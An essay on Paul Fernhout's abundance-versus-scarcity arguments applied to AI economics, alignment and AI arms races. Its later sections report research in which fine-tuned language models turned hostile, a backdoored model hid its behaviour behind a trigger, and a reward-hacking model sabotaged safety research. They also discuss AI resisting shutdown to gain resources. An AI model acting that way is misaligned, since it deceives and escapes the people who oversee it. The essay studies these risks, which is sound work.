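# Paul D. Fernhout's Hacker News comments on AGI, large language models and AI risk

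## Who Paul Fernhout is and what he argues about technology

Paul D. Fernhout is a software developer and essayist who writes about how advanced technology could affect economies and war. He comments as pdfernhout on Hacker News, a discussion site that the startup investor Y Combinator runs. Much of his writing returns to the claim that the century's biggest challenge is the irony of "technologies of abundance in the hands of those thinking in ...". He used this claim as his signature in david_c's thread *Learning in a post-scarcity environment II* (2010), on a mailing list about abundance.

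The technologies he has in mind include nanotechnology, biotechnology, nuclear power, robotics, AI, computer networks and bureaucracy. People with a scarcity outlook assume there is not enough to go round, so they compete for what there is and guard what they have, while people with an abundance outlook assume technology can meet everyone's needs if people choose to use it that way. Fernhout believes the world could have had abundance for everyone decades ago, and that inherited ideas about wealth stand in the way.

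He set this out most fully for The World Transformed, a series on coming changes in technology and society, which published a profile of him and a short interview. Neither is dated, but both refer to the novelist James P. Hogan, who died in 2010, as "the late", and the interview refers to 2015 as in the future. They give Fernhout's view from before the debate about chatbots.

### Why he calls it irony

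Fernhout finds it ironic that people turn a tool into a weapon when it could have ended the shortage they are fighting about. In the interview he compares these people to two thirsty people who try to drown each other in a Great Lake because they fear there is too little water. People build nuclear missiles to fight over oil fields when they could build power plants. They engineer plagues for ethnic wars over farmland when biotechnology could grow enough food for everybody. They make military robots to force other people to work like factory robots when they could make robots to do the factory work.

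His most developed example is the armed drone. He argues that the United States, fearing limited oil supplies, spent public money on robots that blow up people and things. For a similar sum, it could have developed robots that help people and built solar-thermal plants, which make electricity from the sun's heat. In david_c's thread, he added that a drone lets somebody in New York State see what is happening on the other side of the planet and intervene there in real time. He reasoned that a society that can do that does not need the economic order it sends the drone to defend. He called this "ironically hilarious" and terribly sad, and said that humour was all he had left because arguments from economics, morality and common sense had failed.

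The example depends on the premise that the drones are there because of the oil, which Fernhout mostly takes for granted, though in the thread he puts it as a question ("Why is the USA even in the Middle East? To get oil?"). But the campaign he cites there, the CIA's fourteen-month hunt for the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud, is hard to describe as a fight over oil. Fernhout quotes a *New Yorker* report that the hunt took sixteen missile strikes and killed between 207 and 321 other people. Those numbers are strong evidence that the campaign was brutal and inept, but it would be ironic in his sense only if solar plants would have removed the reason for the strikes, and they would remove only a reason that had to do with energy.

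He worries less about waste than about humanity destroying itself. In 2010 he wrote that older wars involved a great deal of burning and looting, but the people who fought them had no nuclear weapons, engineered plagues or self-replicating robots. Using tools that powerful from a scarcity perspective, he argued, "will almost certainly result in the annihilation of all humanity", whether through malice, feuding or accident. He offers no calculation to support "almost certainly", but he observes that the world has been lucky with its nuclear weapons so far and asks how long such luck can hold as the number of dangerous tools grows. He refers readers to his essay *Recognizing irony is a key to transcending militarism* for a longer version of the argument.

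### From runaway robots to human values

Fernhout came to these views from robotics. By his own account, reported in The World Transformed, he spent time around Hans Moravec's robotics lab at Carnegie Mellon University while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*, a book that imagines intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He also managed a robotics laboratory at Princeton University. At North Carolina State University in the 1980s, he wrote what may have been the first simulation of self-replicating robots that cannibalised one another, though he had not intended them to. After he gave a talk on it around 1988, someone from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, patted him on the back and said "Keep up the good work", a remark he has never been quite sure how to interpret.

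He left robotics and artificial life soon afterwards, partly because he feared that such technology might harm humanity if it "wakes up in a bad mood or replicates out of control". The profile still lists this as an important concern, but he came to see the people building the technology as a bigger problem. He thinks their feelings about scarcity and abundance shape what they decide to make, and that a machine designed to hurt people is more likely to hurt its makers than one that merely goes wrong.

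In Fernhout's later view, a perfectly obedient robot is still dangerous if its owner wants it for a war over farmland, and no improvement to the robot will help with that. A safer design or a reliable off switch would address only the risk of runaway machines.

Fernhout also sees a reason to hurry, because he expects a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. He suspects that people's direction going into it will have a lot to do with their direction coming out. He grants that social problems should get easier to solve as technology improves, but says that by then it may be too late, because societies that go in fighting each other with ruthless machines will already have set their course. He hedges this more than his other claims ("if anything can make a difference at all"), and he needs to, because people who can't see past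 the singularity can't know that kindness beforehand will carry through it.

Fernhout credits Hogan's fiction, especially the 1982 novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, with making him aware of the choice between the two outlooks. In the book, robots raise the first human settlers of a distant planet, who grow up with machines that make plenty of everything and have no use for money. Officials and soldiers then arrive from Earth, expecting to take charge. The plot gives Fernhout's argument a comparison between two groups that both have advanced technology but differ in how they think about wealth. When he first read the book, he thought it absurd that the newcomers would cling to their ideology for so long with abundance in front of them, but he now finds it "all too prescient". However, Hogan chose the outcome of the comparison, and his settlers start on a planet with no landlords, borders or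 debts.

### Is there enough to go round?

Fernhout's whole argument depends on abundance being achievable, which some people friendly to him have doubted. In *a very interesting essay on the collapse of the roman empire*, posted to a mailing list about peer-to-peer cooperation, Michel Bauwens (2009) praised one of Fernhout's essays but objected that even if materials such as iron are never really lost, recovering them in practice is difficult. He also did not think the claim was true of every resource. He preferred to treat nature as limited and to put back what one takes out.

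Chris Watkins, who worked on Appropedia, a site that shares knowledge about sustainable living, made a similar objection in david_c's thread. Fernhout had attacked New York State's school standards for teaching first-graders that wants exceed resources, which he called training for "collective suicide". Watkins replied that a post-scarcity world, in which most goods are so cheap that access to them need not depend on paid work, does not exist yet. The standards seemed to him to describe the present world fairly.

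Fernhout answered that healthy people's wants have limits, that much present scarcity is artificial (publishers restrict digital goods that cost almost nothing to copy), and that economic beliefs can be self-fulfilling. To support the last claim, he cited an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. Pairs usually cooperated when the game was called the "Community Game" and betrayed each other when it was called the "Wall Street Game". The name predicted players' choices much better than their reputations for being cooperative did.

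This experiment is the best evidence in his post, and it supports part of his argument by showing that people in an identical situation behave differently when they think about it differently. But both players in a pair were given the same name for the game, so the experiment did not test what happens to someone who thinks he is playing the Community Game while his opponent is playing the Wall Street Game. That is the situation a country fears when it considers disarming first.

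Fernhout also changes the meaning of "scarcity" when he paraphrases the standards. They use the word as economists do, to mean that people cannot have everything at once and so must choose, which is true even in a rich and peaceful society. Fernhout turns this into a lesson that children will have to "fight over" things, an idea that is not in the passage he quotes. By the end of his reply, he settles on a more modest position, that the world is already "half-way" to post-scarcity.

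Watkins suggested a still smaller claim. He would have contrasted win-win with zero-sum thinking, and he noted that "post-scarcity" means much more than that. He seems right. To show that two countries are foolish to fight over oil, Fernhout needs to show only that both would do better by spending the money on something else, not that goods will become nearly free. Giving up the stronger claim would weaken his case against militarism only a little, but it would do much more damage to his hopes for an economy without much paid work.

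### Four kinds of security

Fernhout wants to replace armed competition with a different idea of safety, which he had worked out before the profile appeared. In *Intrinsic Security vs. Extrinsic Security*, Fernhout (2009) distinguishes safety built into a system from safety added afterwards. A town has intrinsic security if the things it depends on are hard to disrupt. For example, insulated houses with solar panels stay warm whatever happens to a pipeline abroad. Extrinsic security relies on guards and weapons, such as soldiers posted along the pipeline. He takes the analogy from software, where developers who leave security to the end seldom achieve it. He admitted that the terms were not mainstream (a web search for "extrinsic security" gave him about 375 results) and that better ones might exist.

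Fernhout also distinguishes mutual security from unilateral security, and credits the distinction to Morton Deutsch, a psychologist who studied how conflicts get resolved. A country seeks mutual security when it tries to protect itself by making its rivals safer too, for instance by helping a poor neighbour prosper so that the neighbour has less reason to attack. It seeks unilateral security when it tries to protect itself by making its rivals less safe. Fernhout's example is the American doctrine of strategic superiority, which he thinks threatens most of the rest of the world.

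He cites the energy analysts Amory and Hunter Lovins for the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic security. Their book *Brittle Power* began as a study for the Pentagon in 1982. Looking back on it in YES! Magazine's *What Is Real Security* (2002), they reported that only a few people could cut off three-quarters of the eastern states' oil and gas supply or black out any major city. In *How to Get Real Security*, Lovins (2002) told a military audience a few months after the September 11 attacks that "you can't effectively guard an open society", especially one that has spent decades building such weak points into its water, telecoms and transport.

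That is good support for sturdier infrastructure but weaker support for mutual security, because whether security is intrinsic doesn't depend on whether it is mutual. A country could cover its roofs with solar panels and spend the savings on missiles, which would make it intrinsically secure but no less threatening. Allies who station troops on one another's soil have mutual security that is thoroughly extrinsic. Fernhout tends to combine the two ideas as "mutual intrinsic security", but the Lovinses' findings about pipelines don't show whether rivals become less hostile once the pipelines no longer matter.

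Fernhout's arithmetic is less careful than his concepts. He compares the $420 billion in subsidies that one solar plan requested over forty years with an American defence budget of about $1,000 billion a year, and concludes that money is no obstacle to converting the country "in even one year". But subsidies are only part of the cost of such a conversion, and more money would not make it possible to finish forty years of construction in one. His figure for the defence budget is also inconsistent. A little earlier he equates $100 billion with about 15 percent of it, which implies a total of about $670 billion. With either figure, the subsidies are small compared with forty years of defence spending, which is enough to support his point about priorities.

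Fernhout argues that the United States was strong in the Second World War because it entered with robust industry and a healthy, educated population, not because it had much of an army. This is plausible, but the industry won the war by producing ships, tanks and aircraft, so the case shows intrinsic strength as a foundation for extrinsic force. Fernhout allows for that. He says he would not object to a trillion-dollar security budget if it paid for a healthy and prosperous country. He objects to weapons spending that makes others hostile and so creates a need for more weapons.

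### How Hacker News works

Fernhout developed these ideas in essays and on mailing lists, among people who mostly shared his hopes. Hacker News readers, many of whom work in the technology industry, are less sympathetic. Users submit links or questions, and other users vote them up. A submission's rank on the front page depends on its votes and age, and most drop down the page within a day. Each submission has a comment page where replies appear indented beneath the comments they answer, so a single page can hold dozens of separate arguments.

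Users can also vote comments up, which moves them higher on the page. Only accounts that have earned enough points from other users can vote a comment down, and a comment with a negative score fades to grey. A comment's exact score is visible only to its author. So when one of Fernhout's comments has no reply, readers cannot tell whether people agreed with it, disagreed, or never scrolled that far.

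## His comments on AI companies, language models and work

Fernhout's Hacker News comments on particular AI companies and chatbots are hard to trace, and the best guide to his views on AI and work is his profile in The World Transformed. The profile predates today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google is the only company the profile mentions that now builds these models. One of Fernhout's essays on turning scarcity-based institutions into post-scarcity ones was about Google.

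His argument applies largely unchanged to AI companies. Computers, robots and AI can make most goods plentiful, but the people who build these technologies mostly work for competing firms and take competition for granted. So firms will sell the goods only to people who can pay, while machines take over the jobs that most people rely on for income. Fernhout thinks this will continue until people change how they think about wealth and change their institutions to match.

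### Does one free good make the others free?

Fernhout's first computer was a KIM-1 with one kilobyte of memory, which his father helped him buy. Over the next three decades, the capacity he could buy for the same price grew about a million-fold, doubling roughly every eighteen months. He expected this growth to continue for at least another couple of decades, until a phone could hold all the music ever recorded and the Library of Congress, with room left for a video of its owner's every waking moment.

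He has been exploring the more ambitious idea that when the price of any one core good, such as computing, falls towards zero, it pulls down the prices of all other major goods. He says this creates "divide-by-zero errors in mainstream economic equations".

Suppose a restaurant meal costs $10, of which $6 pays for labour and computing and $4 for land and energy. If machines make the labour and computing free, the meal still costs $4. In general, if a share *s* of a good's price pays for inputs that become free, the new price is (1 − *s*) times the old one, which is zero only if *s* is 1.

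Fernhout could reply that this stops too early, because producing energy also takes labour and computing. If the $4 consists of $2.50 for energy and $1.50 for land, and $1.50 of the energy bill pays people to build and run power plants, then having machines do that work too would reduce the energy cost to $1 and the price of the meal to $2.50. Someone could find more labour to remove at each earlier stage, such as making the steel for the power plant and mining the ore. But that would not remove the $1.50 for land, or whatever the owner of the ore charges for it. The price of everything would fall to zero only if every cost could be traced entirely to the one good that had become free.

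Land might even get more expensive. People who spend less on food have more to spend on other things, and if many of them want to live in the same few places, they will bid up the price of homes there.

Fernhout's own example is evidence against the strong claim. While his computers improved a million-fold, restaurant meals stayed far from free, and housing, college and medical care in the United States became more expensive. But AI is a better candidate for his core good than computing was. Computer chips were never a large part of the cost of a meal, but labour is a large part of almost every price, and machines that could farm, drive and cook would replace it. That makes a weaker version of his claim plausible, that most goods and services will get much cheaper but land and raw materials will not.

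Lower prices don't help people much if their incomes have fallen faster. A cook who earns $20 an hour can buy two $10 meals with an hour's pay. If a machine can do the job for $1 an hour, no restaurant will pay a person much more than that, and even if the price of a meal falls to $4, an hour's pay buys only a quarter of one. Nothing like this had happened across the economy by late 2026, when most people in rich countries who wanted a job still had one. That isn't strong evidence against Fernhout, because he didn't say when it would happen.

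### Who keeps the other $6?

Diners benefit from cheaper cooking only if the restaurant lowers its prices. If it has no rivals, it can go on charging $10 and keep the $6. Fernhout expects people to miss out on gains from technology in similar ways because those with a scarcity outlook create organisations that ration wealth.

He saw that outlook among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He complained in online forums that many of them embraced 21st-century technology but had never examined their 19th-century beliefs about competition and markets. He thought the same beliefs drove many small high-tech startups in the United States, the kind of company the owner of Hacker News invests in.

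Fernhout also says competition leads people to look for expensive "magic bullets" with profit potential when cheaper things, such as vegetables, sidewalks and companionship, would do people more good. His warning about machines designed to hurt people also covers those that firms build for "competitive commercial reasons". A company's chatbot trained to keep lonely customers talking so that they keep paying might be a mild case, though the example isn't his.

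However, competition would also bring the price of the meal down to $4. If a second restaurant opens across the road with the same machines, it can charge $9, and the first can respond by charging $8, until neither can go lower without losing money. The price stays at $10 only if something keeps the second restaurant out, such as a patent on the machines. So Fernhout has a better case against patents, copyright and monopolies, which keep prices high for things that are cheap to make, than against competition in general.

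It's also doubtful that anyone's outlook explains why firms behave as they do. Suppose a town has ten firms. Each pays $100,000 a year in wages, and its workers spend all of it in equal amounts at the ten firms. Each firm could replace its workers with AI for $20,000 a year. If only one firm does this, it saves $80,000 and loses $10,000 in sales to its former workers. If its machines make goods for almost nothing, nearly all of those lost sales are lost profit, so the firm comes out about $70,000 ahead. But if all ten firms do it, each saves $80,000 and loses $100,000 in sales, so they all end up worse off and nobody in the town has a job. An owner who believed wholeheartedly in abundance would have the same incentive to replace the workers, because doing so leaves the firm about $70,000 better off whatever the other nine do.

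Fernhout does have some evidence that incentives matter less than people assume. He cites a talk by the writer Dan Pink about research on motivation, which he thinks undermines the case for basing an information economy on financial incentives and competition. But Pink is explaining why individuals do good work. A programmer may care more about purpose than salary, but her employer will still go out of business if it can't pay its bills.

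His remarks on history also give his view little support. He thinks the two outlooks go back thousands of years, and he mentions scholars who see the Garden of Eden story as a reflection of the change from hunting and gathering to the toil of farming. He attributes this change partly to population growth and the rise of powerful bureaucracies. If so, people's circumstances changed their outlook, and not only the other way round.

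A better answer is that people write the rules that create the incentives. Fernhout makes this point himself when he says that myths about wealth can "create reality" by encouraging bad government policy, such as letting firms keep their profits while the public bears the costs of pollution, disease and war. In the imaginary town, a law that gave workers a share in the machines would give them something to spend after they lost their jobs, whatever the owners believed. Beliefs still matter in this answer, but mainly those of voters and legislators. Persuading the people who run AI companies to think in terms of abundance would achieve less than Fernhout's signature suggests, unless they also used their influence to change the law.

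### A basic income

One of Fernhout's remedies is a basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. He has written an essay on why millionaires should support one. A basic income would help the cook because someone with no wage could still buy a $4 meal.

In *AI*, the essayist Pueyo describes a basic income as an equal claim on whatever is still scarce. He imagines paying everybody $10,000 a month in a world where food, transport and energy cost almost nothing and a humanoid robot costs $1,000. A limited income would still be needed to stop people from taking everything they want ("why not 50 beach houses?"). If the government doubled the payment, factories could make more robots, but the amount of coast is fixed, so sellers of beach houses would mostly raise their prices.

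This doesn't fit well with Fernhout's claim about falling prices. If all prices went to zero, nobody would need an income. A basic income also doesn't fit well with an adage that influenced him, the novelist Iain Banks's "Money is a sign of poverty". He could defend it as a temporary measure while many people have lost their wages but most things still have a price.

It would also be hard to pay for. Governments get much of their revenue by taxing wages, which would shrink as more people came to need the payments. Taxing the $6 of labour and computing in the meal would raise nothing once those were free. The government would have to tax what was still valuable, such as land, energy and the profits of whoever owned the machines, and those owners would have good reason to resist.

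*Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, the transcript of an October 2025 panel, covers practical limits of this kind and evidence from existing cash-transfer programmes. Asterisk Magazine hosted the panel with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and the Swiss network SwissNex. The panel also discussed alternatives, including "predistribution", which means spreading ownership and earning power more widely from the start so that less income needs to be redistributed later.

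### Free software and the five economies

Free software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on, is a kind of predistribution, because it gives people the tool itself rather than a share of what it earns. Fernhout recommends this approach, and he and his wife, Cynthia Kurtz, have released several free programs, including a garden simulator to help people grow their own food. At the time of the profile they were working on a new version of Rakontu, which lets small groups share stories and make sense of them together. He also admires how volunteers organise themselves to produce Debian, a free operating system, and offers this as an example of a better social process.

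The nearest equivalent to free software among language models is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Such models make it harder for one company to charge whatever it likes. But running a model takes chips and electricity even if the download is free, and an unemployed cook who downloads one still doesn't have a kitchen. Free software is a good remedy for scarcity caused by copyright, but it does much less about scarcity caused by who owns the land and buildings.

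Fernhout's video presentation *Five Interwoven Economies* describes subsistence, gift, exchange, planned and theft economies. For example, someone can get a meal by growing and cooking it, accepting it from a neighbour, buying it in a restaurant, eating in a government-run canteen, or stealing it. Fernhout wanted to help people think about how the balance between these economies might shift as goods become more abundant. He hopes that 3D printing will let people make more for themselves and that free software will expand the gift economy.

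The list is useful because people who argue about AI and jobs often assume that nobody can get a meal without a wage. It also helps that the list includes theft, which is what some writers call the training of language models on their books without permission. But all five ways of getting a meal use land and energy. If a society relies more on gifts and less on exchange, different people decide how to use the land, but the amount of land is still limited.

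### What stays scarce

MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* makes a similar objection to the idea of abundance in general. It argues that some constraints will remain even if machines can make most things very cheaply.

Other people's attention may stay scarce. MIT FutureTech gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that details such as handwritten notes on cups had led more customers to sit and stay. If diners feel the same way, some of the $6 in the restaurant meal will never go to zero, because they are paying for a person to serve them. One coffee chain is not much evidence about the whole economy, and baristas' wages depend on customers who have incomes of their own. Still, the example is some evidence against both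 the claim that prices will fall to zero and the expectation that machines will do nearly all paid work.

Fernhout's best reply, which is reconstructed here and not his own, would be to concede that prices won't fall to zero and say his argument never required it. He needs only the necessities of a decent life to become cheap enough to guarantee to everyone. The land and energy needed for a $4 meal are finite, but a country with enough of both to feed everyone can allocate them so that no one goes hungry. Beach houses would still be scarce, and people could bid for them or draw lots, but nobody's survival would depend on the result. This reply fits his earlier argument that healthy people's wants have limits and, unlike the claim about falling prices, is consistent with the meal example.

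He would still have to explain how the guarantee comes about. *AI and the Human Condition*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, offers some hope that abundance itself would help. On this view, it seems odd that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025, and ideas about property would probably change considerably as goods became abundant. Fernhout would welcome that change, but he doesn't expect it to happen by itself.

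Workers' loss of bargaining power is another reason for doubt. Workers won many of their past gains by threatening to stop work, and that threat has little force when machines can do the work instead. Owners of land and machines would then have less need to share than they do now. If Fernhout wants new rules about who benefits from AI, they will be easier to get while employers still need employees.

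## His comments on arms races and alignment

Fernhout was thinking about arms races between countries when he wrote about drones and oil, and much of his argument also applies to AI. A race between countries to build military AI might start a war, while a race between companies to sell AI mostly puts their investors' money and their workers' jobs at risk.

His Hacker News profile, under the name pdfernhout, displays his motto with the word "still" added, so that it describes technologies of abundance in the hands of people "still" thinking in terms of scarcity. The word suggests that the scarcity outlook is left over from an earlier time. Fernhout likes Albert Einstein's remark that harnessing the atom changed everything except how people think, and extends it to AI, robotics and biotechnology. But he made the arguments behind the motto elsewhere, around 2010, about a decade before the 2023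 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

### Robots trained to bite

Fernhout compares people who build robots to dog breeders. A dog may bite its owner by accident, but he thinks a dog trained to bite other people is much more likely to do so. He expects the same of machines built to hurt an enemy or a competitor.

A guard dog might bite its owner for at least two reasons. It might mistake him for a burglar in the dark, or its training might have made it more aggressive towards everyone. Weapons can also misidentify their targets, and better sensors would help with that, but not with aggression caused by training.

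Fernhout offers no evidence that machines can go wrong in the second way. He wasn't writing about language models, but an experiment on them comes close to testing his claim. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave them about 6 percent of the time.

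This is surprisingly good evidence for Fernhout. Nobody trained the model to dislike people, but training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to change how it talked about them. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. Its hostile answers also appeared only with the trigger, so someone testing it without knowing the trigger would have thought it was fine.

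But the experiment differs from his case in who gets hurt. The insecure code harmed the user who had asked for help, whereas a military robot learns to harm outsiders on its owner's orders. Betley and colleagues showed that a model trained to betray its users can become hostile towards people in general, which leaves open whether a model trained to attack enemies could come to betray its users.

The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted the code for a computer security class. This model gave almost no hostile answers. The code was equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference must have come from the apparent reason for writing it. An army could presumably present its training examples as lawful defence, and its robots might then learn to fight without learning to be malicious.

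Later experiments support both the worry and a possible remedy. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were hostile or harmful. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider damage, although the model still cheated. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely undo the effect.

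Fernhout was right that the effects of harmful training can spread beyond its intended target, which many engineers would have doubted in 2010. His word "intentionally" needs qualifying, though. He thinks a machine is more dangerous to its makers if they intend harm, while these experiments suggest that the danger depends on whether the training makes the harm look malicious. Someone who secretly trains a chatbot to cheat customers therefore has more to fear from it than someone who openly trains a robot to shoot down missiles.

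### Would kind makers be enough?

Fernhout expects that whatever people build before a singularity will grow far beyond its original purpose. He borrows a question from the novelist David Brin, asking what values and assumptions that future will grow from. He hopes that machines made by people who care about each other will turn out better than those made by people preparing to fight.

The usual objection in AI safety is that good intentions don't determine what a capable machine will do. Such a machine has reason to acquire money, energy and equipment, and to stop people from switching it off, because these things help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

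Hacker News users argued about this, in relation to Bostrom rather than Fernhout, in evilcat1337's thread *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, which looked back at Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A user called hiAndrewQuinn explained instrumental convergence by pointing out that nearly all people find money useful, even when their goals are very different. People also get tired of things, so even a keen surfer eventually stops to eat or sleep. An AI built to surf would have no such limit, and might redirect the world's energy supplies to make the biggest possible waves and raise its "SurfScore".

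This is a particular problem for Fernhout because his case for abundance relies on people's wants having limits. The surfing AI would never have enough waves, so it would treat everything as scarce however much there was, even if its builders believed in abundance and wanted everyone to enjoy the beach.

A more sensible goal doesn't obviously help. Suppose a well-meaning government builds a system to make sure that a town never runs out of food. One full granary makes a shortage unlikely, and even a hundredth reduces the chance a little. If the system's only goal is to minimize that chance, it has a reason to take over the next town's fields too. Its makers would have to specify when it should stop and what belongs to other people, which is hard.

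Another user in the thread, krisoft, expected an AI's makers to keep adjusting it until they thought it shared their goals, and to "strangle the AGI in its cradle" if it didn't. That only works if they can tell whether it shares their goals. The model with the hidden trigger passed ordinary tests, and a third user, ben_w, doubted that he would know what "game" an AI was playing even if he had written its goal himself.

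However, krisoft's main point supports Fernhout. Another commenter, the8472, had argued that getting an AI to care about humans at all is 99 percent of the work, so an AI that keeps people alive but miserable is unlikely. Krisoft asked who "we" were supposed to be. He argued that somebody builds the machine to get rich or defeat an enemy, and it may do exactly what that person wants while everyone else suffers, with "a few lords reigning over suffering masses". Fernhout sees the same danger in an obedient robot with a bad owner. In reply, ben_w said that being able to make an AI serve its masters would already be an improvement, pointing out that researchers hadn't yet solved this easier half of the problem.

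Fernhout's programme would help most if other people had solved alignment, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose builders have a 10 percent chance of giving a powerful system the goals they intend, and a 50 percent chance of intending something good for everyone else. If both have to go right, the chance of a good outcome is 5 percent. Converting every builder to Fernhout's outlook would raise the second number to 100 percent, but would raise the chance of a good outcome to only 10 percent. If the engineering were much better and the first number were 90 percent, the same conversion would raise the chance of a good outcome from 45 to 90 percent.

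He could answer that the two numbers aren't independent. Builders who aren't afraid of losing a race can test for longer and abandon designs that look suspicious, so a change of outlook might improve the engineering as well as the intentions. This seems to be the best argument for his view, and it doesn't require kindness to pass from makers to machines. But it does require the builders to slow down, and kindness doesn't make it safe for one builder to slow down alone.

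Organisations can also act against the outlook of their members. A soldier who would never hurt a neighbour may bomb a village when ordered to. In the same thread, zxcb1 recalled that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described corporations and bureaus as "machines of flesh and blood". Fernhout, who counts bureaucracy as a dangerous technology, would probably agree. But if Wiener is right, it isn't enough for most people in a laboratory or an army to be kind, because the organisation can still reward them for racing.

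### When does restraint pay?

Fernhout thinks mutual security suits powerful technology better than unilateral security because technology amplifies whatever people do with it. It helps weapons of mass destruction spread, and it gives people better tools for understanding the world. In 1850, a country that made its neighbour desperate risked an invasion. Doing so is much more dangerous now if the neighbour can build a plague or a swarm of drones.

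That is a good reason for both countries to want restraint, but it doesn't show that either will choose restraint. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers in this table are made up, and a higher number is better for the country that gets it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
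| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B is in the same position, so they both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Telling both governments that they would be better off cooperating changes nothing, because they may already know that.

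Fernhout wants to change what people value, which would change the payoffs. Suppose both countries come to see a world where nobody races as the best outcome, worth 5 to each. If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too, but only 4 by racing. Neither country has a reason to break the truce, so restraint is stable.

But racing is stable as well. If A expects B to race, A prefers to race too, because that gives it 2 instead of 1. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. If falling behind were catastrophic, so that a country that held back alone got −3 instead of 1, *p* would have to be more than five-sixths, or about 83 percent. Two governments that want peace could then still race if each were only 80 percent sure that the other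 would hold back.

Converting only one side also isn't enough. If A values joint restraint at 5 but B still values it at 3, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too. The Community Game experiment left out this case.

Fear of AI does not automatically help either. Suppose the values in the table stay the same, except that both countries come to believe that racing each other would end in a disaster worth 0 to each. A would then prefer to hold back if B raced, because 1 is better than 0, but would still prefer to race if B held back. Each country now wants the other to stop, and each may keep racing in the hope that the other will back down first.

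A way to check compliance with AI treaties would help most. Fernhout has made a relevant proposal, although he didn't have such treaties in mind. He complains that government intelligence agencies concentrate on stealing secrets to fight other nations, and he wants governments to pay for free software that helps ordinary people work out what is going on in the world. Tools like that could help outsiders find large data centres from satellite pictures and electricity records. They would be less good at showing what the computers inside were doing, because training a dangerous model and running a popular chatbot can look much the same from outside. To tell the difference, a country might need inspectors or spies.

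### Deterrence instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that rivals will not trust each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, they think developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, is inescapably a matter of national security.

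Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

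Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that builds superintelligence first might use it to overpower everyone else, or might lose control of it, which could be just as bad for its neighbours. Rivals have a strong motive to interfere whichever outcome they expect, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They conclude that something like this standoff already exists, and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold without a reliable way to verify it.

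In the original table, the risk of sabotage makes racing less attractive even if neither country becomes kinder. Suppose B gets 4 if it races without being stopped, but 0 if A discovers the project and wrecks it. If A's chance of doing so is *q*, racing is worth 4(1 − *q*) to B, while holding back is worth 3. So B will hold back if *q* is more than one in four, which is less than the confidence either country needed when they relied on trust.

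However, this leaves out what happens after the attack. B may retaliate, or A may have bombed an ordinary data centre by mistake. Sabotage also has to come in time, and A may have only a few weeks to notice and act if AI speeds up its own development. Fernhout's question about how long the world's luck with nuclear weapons can last applies here too, since a standoff that works nearly every year will eventually fail.

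A response on LessWrong, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, objects that the difficulty of enforcing a moratorium is no reason not to try diplomacy when human survival is at stake. That is fair, and diplomacy and deterrence are more compatible than they look. Inspectors who could verify a moratorium would also reduce the risk of bombing the wrong building. Hendrycks and colleagues share one of Fernhout's main worries. They oppose a secret American crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, because it would alarm rivals and invite retaliation, and he objects to the American doctrine of strategic superiority for much the same reason. They disagree about the alternative, since Fernhout wants to give rivals less reason to attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter them through fear of the consequences.

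Deterrence between countries does little to restrain competing laboratories in the same country, because they can't legally sabotage one another. But their shared government could make them all hold back at once by passing a law and enforcing it with inspections.
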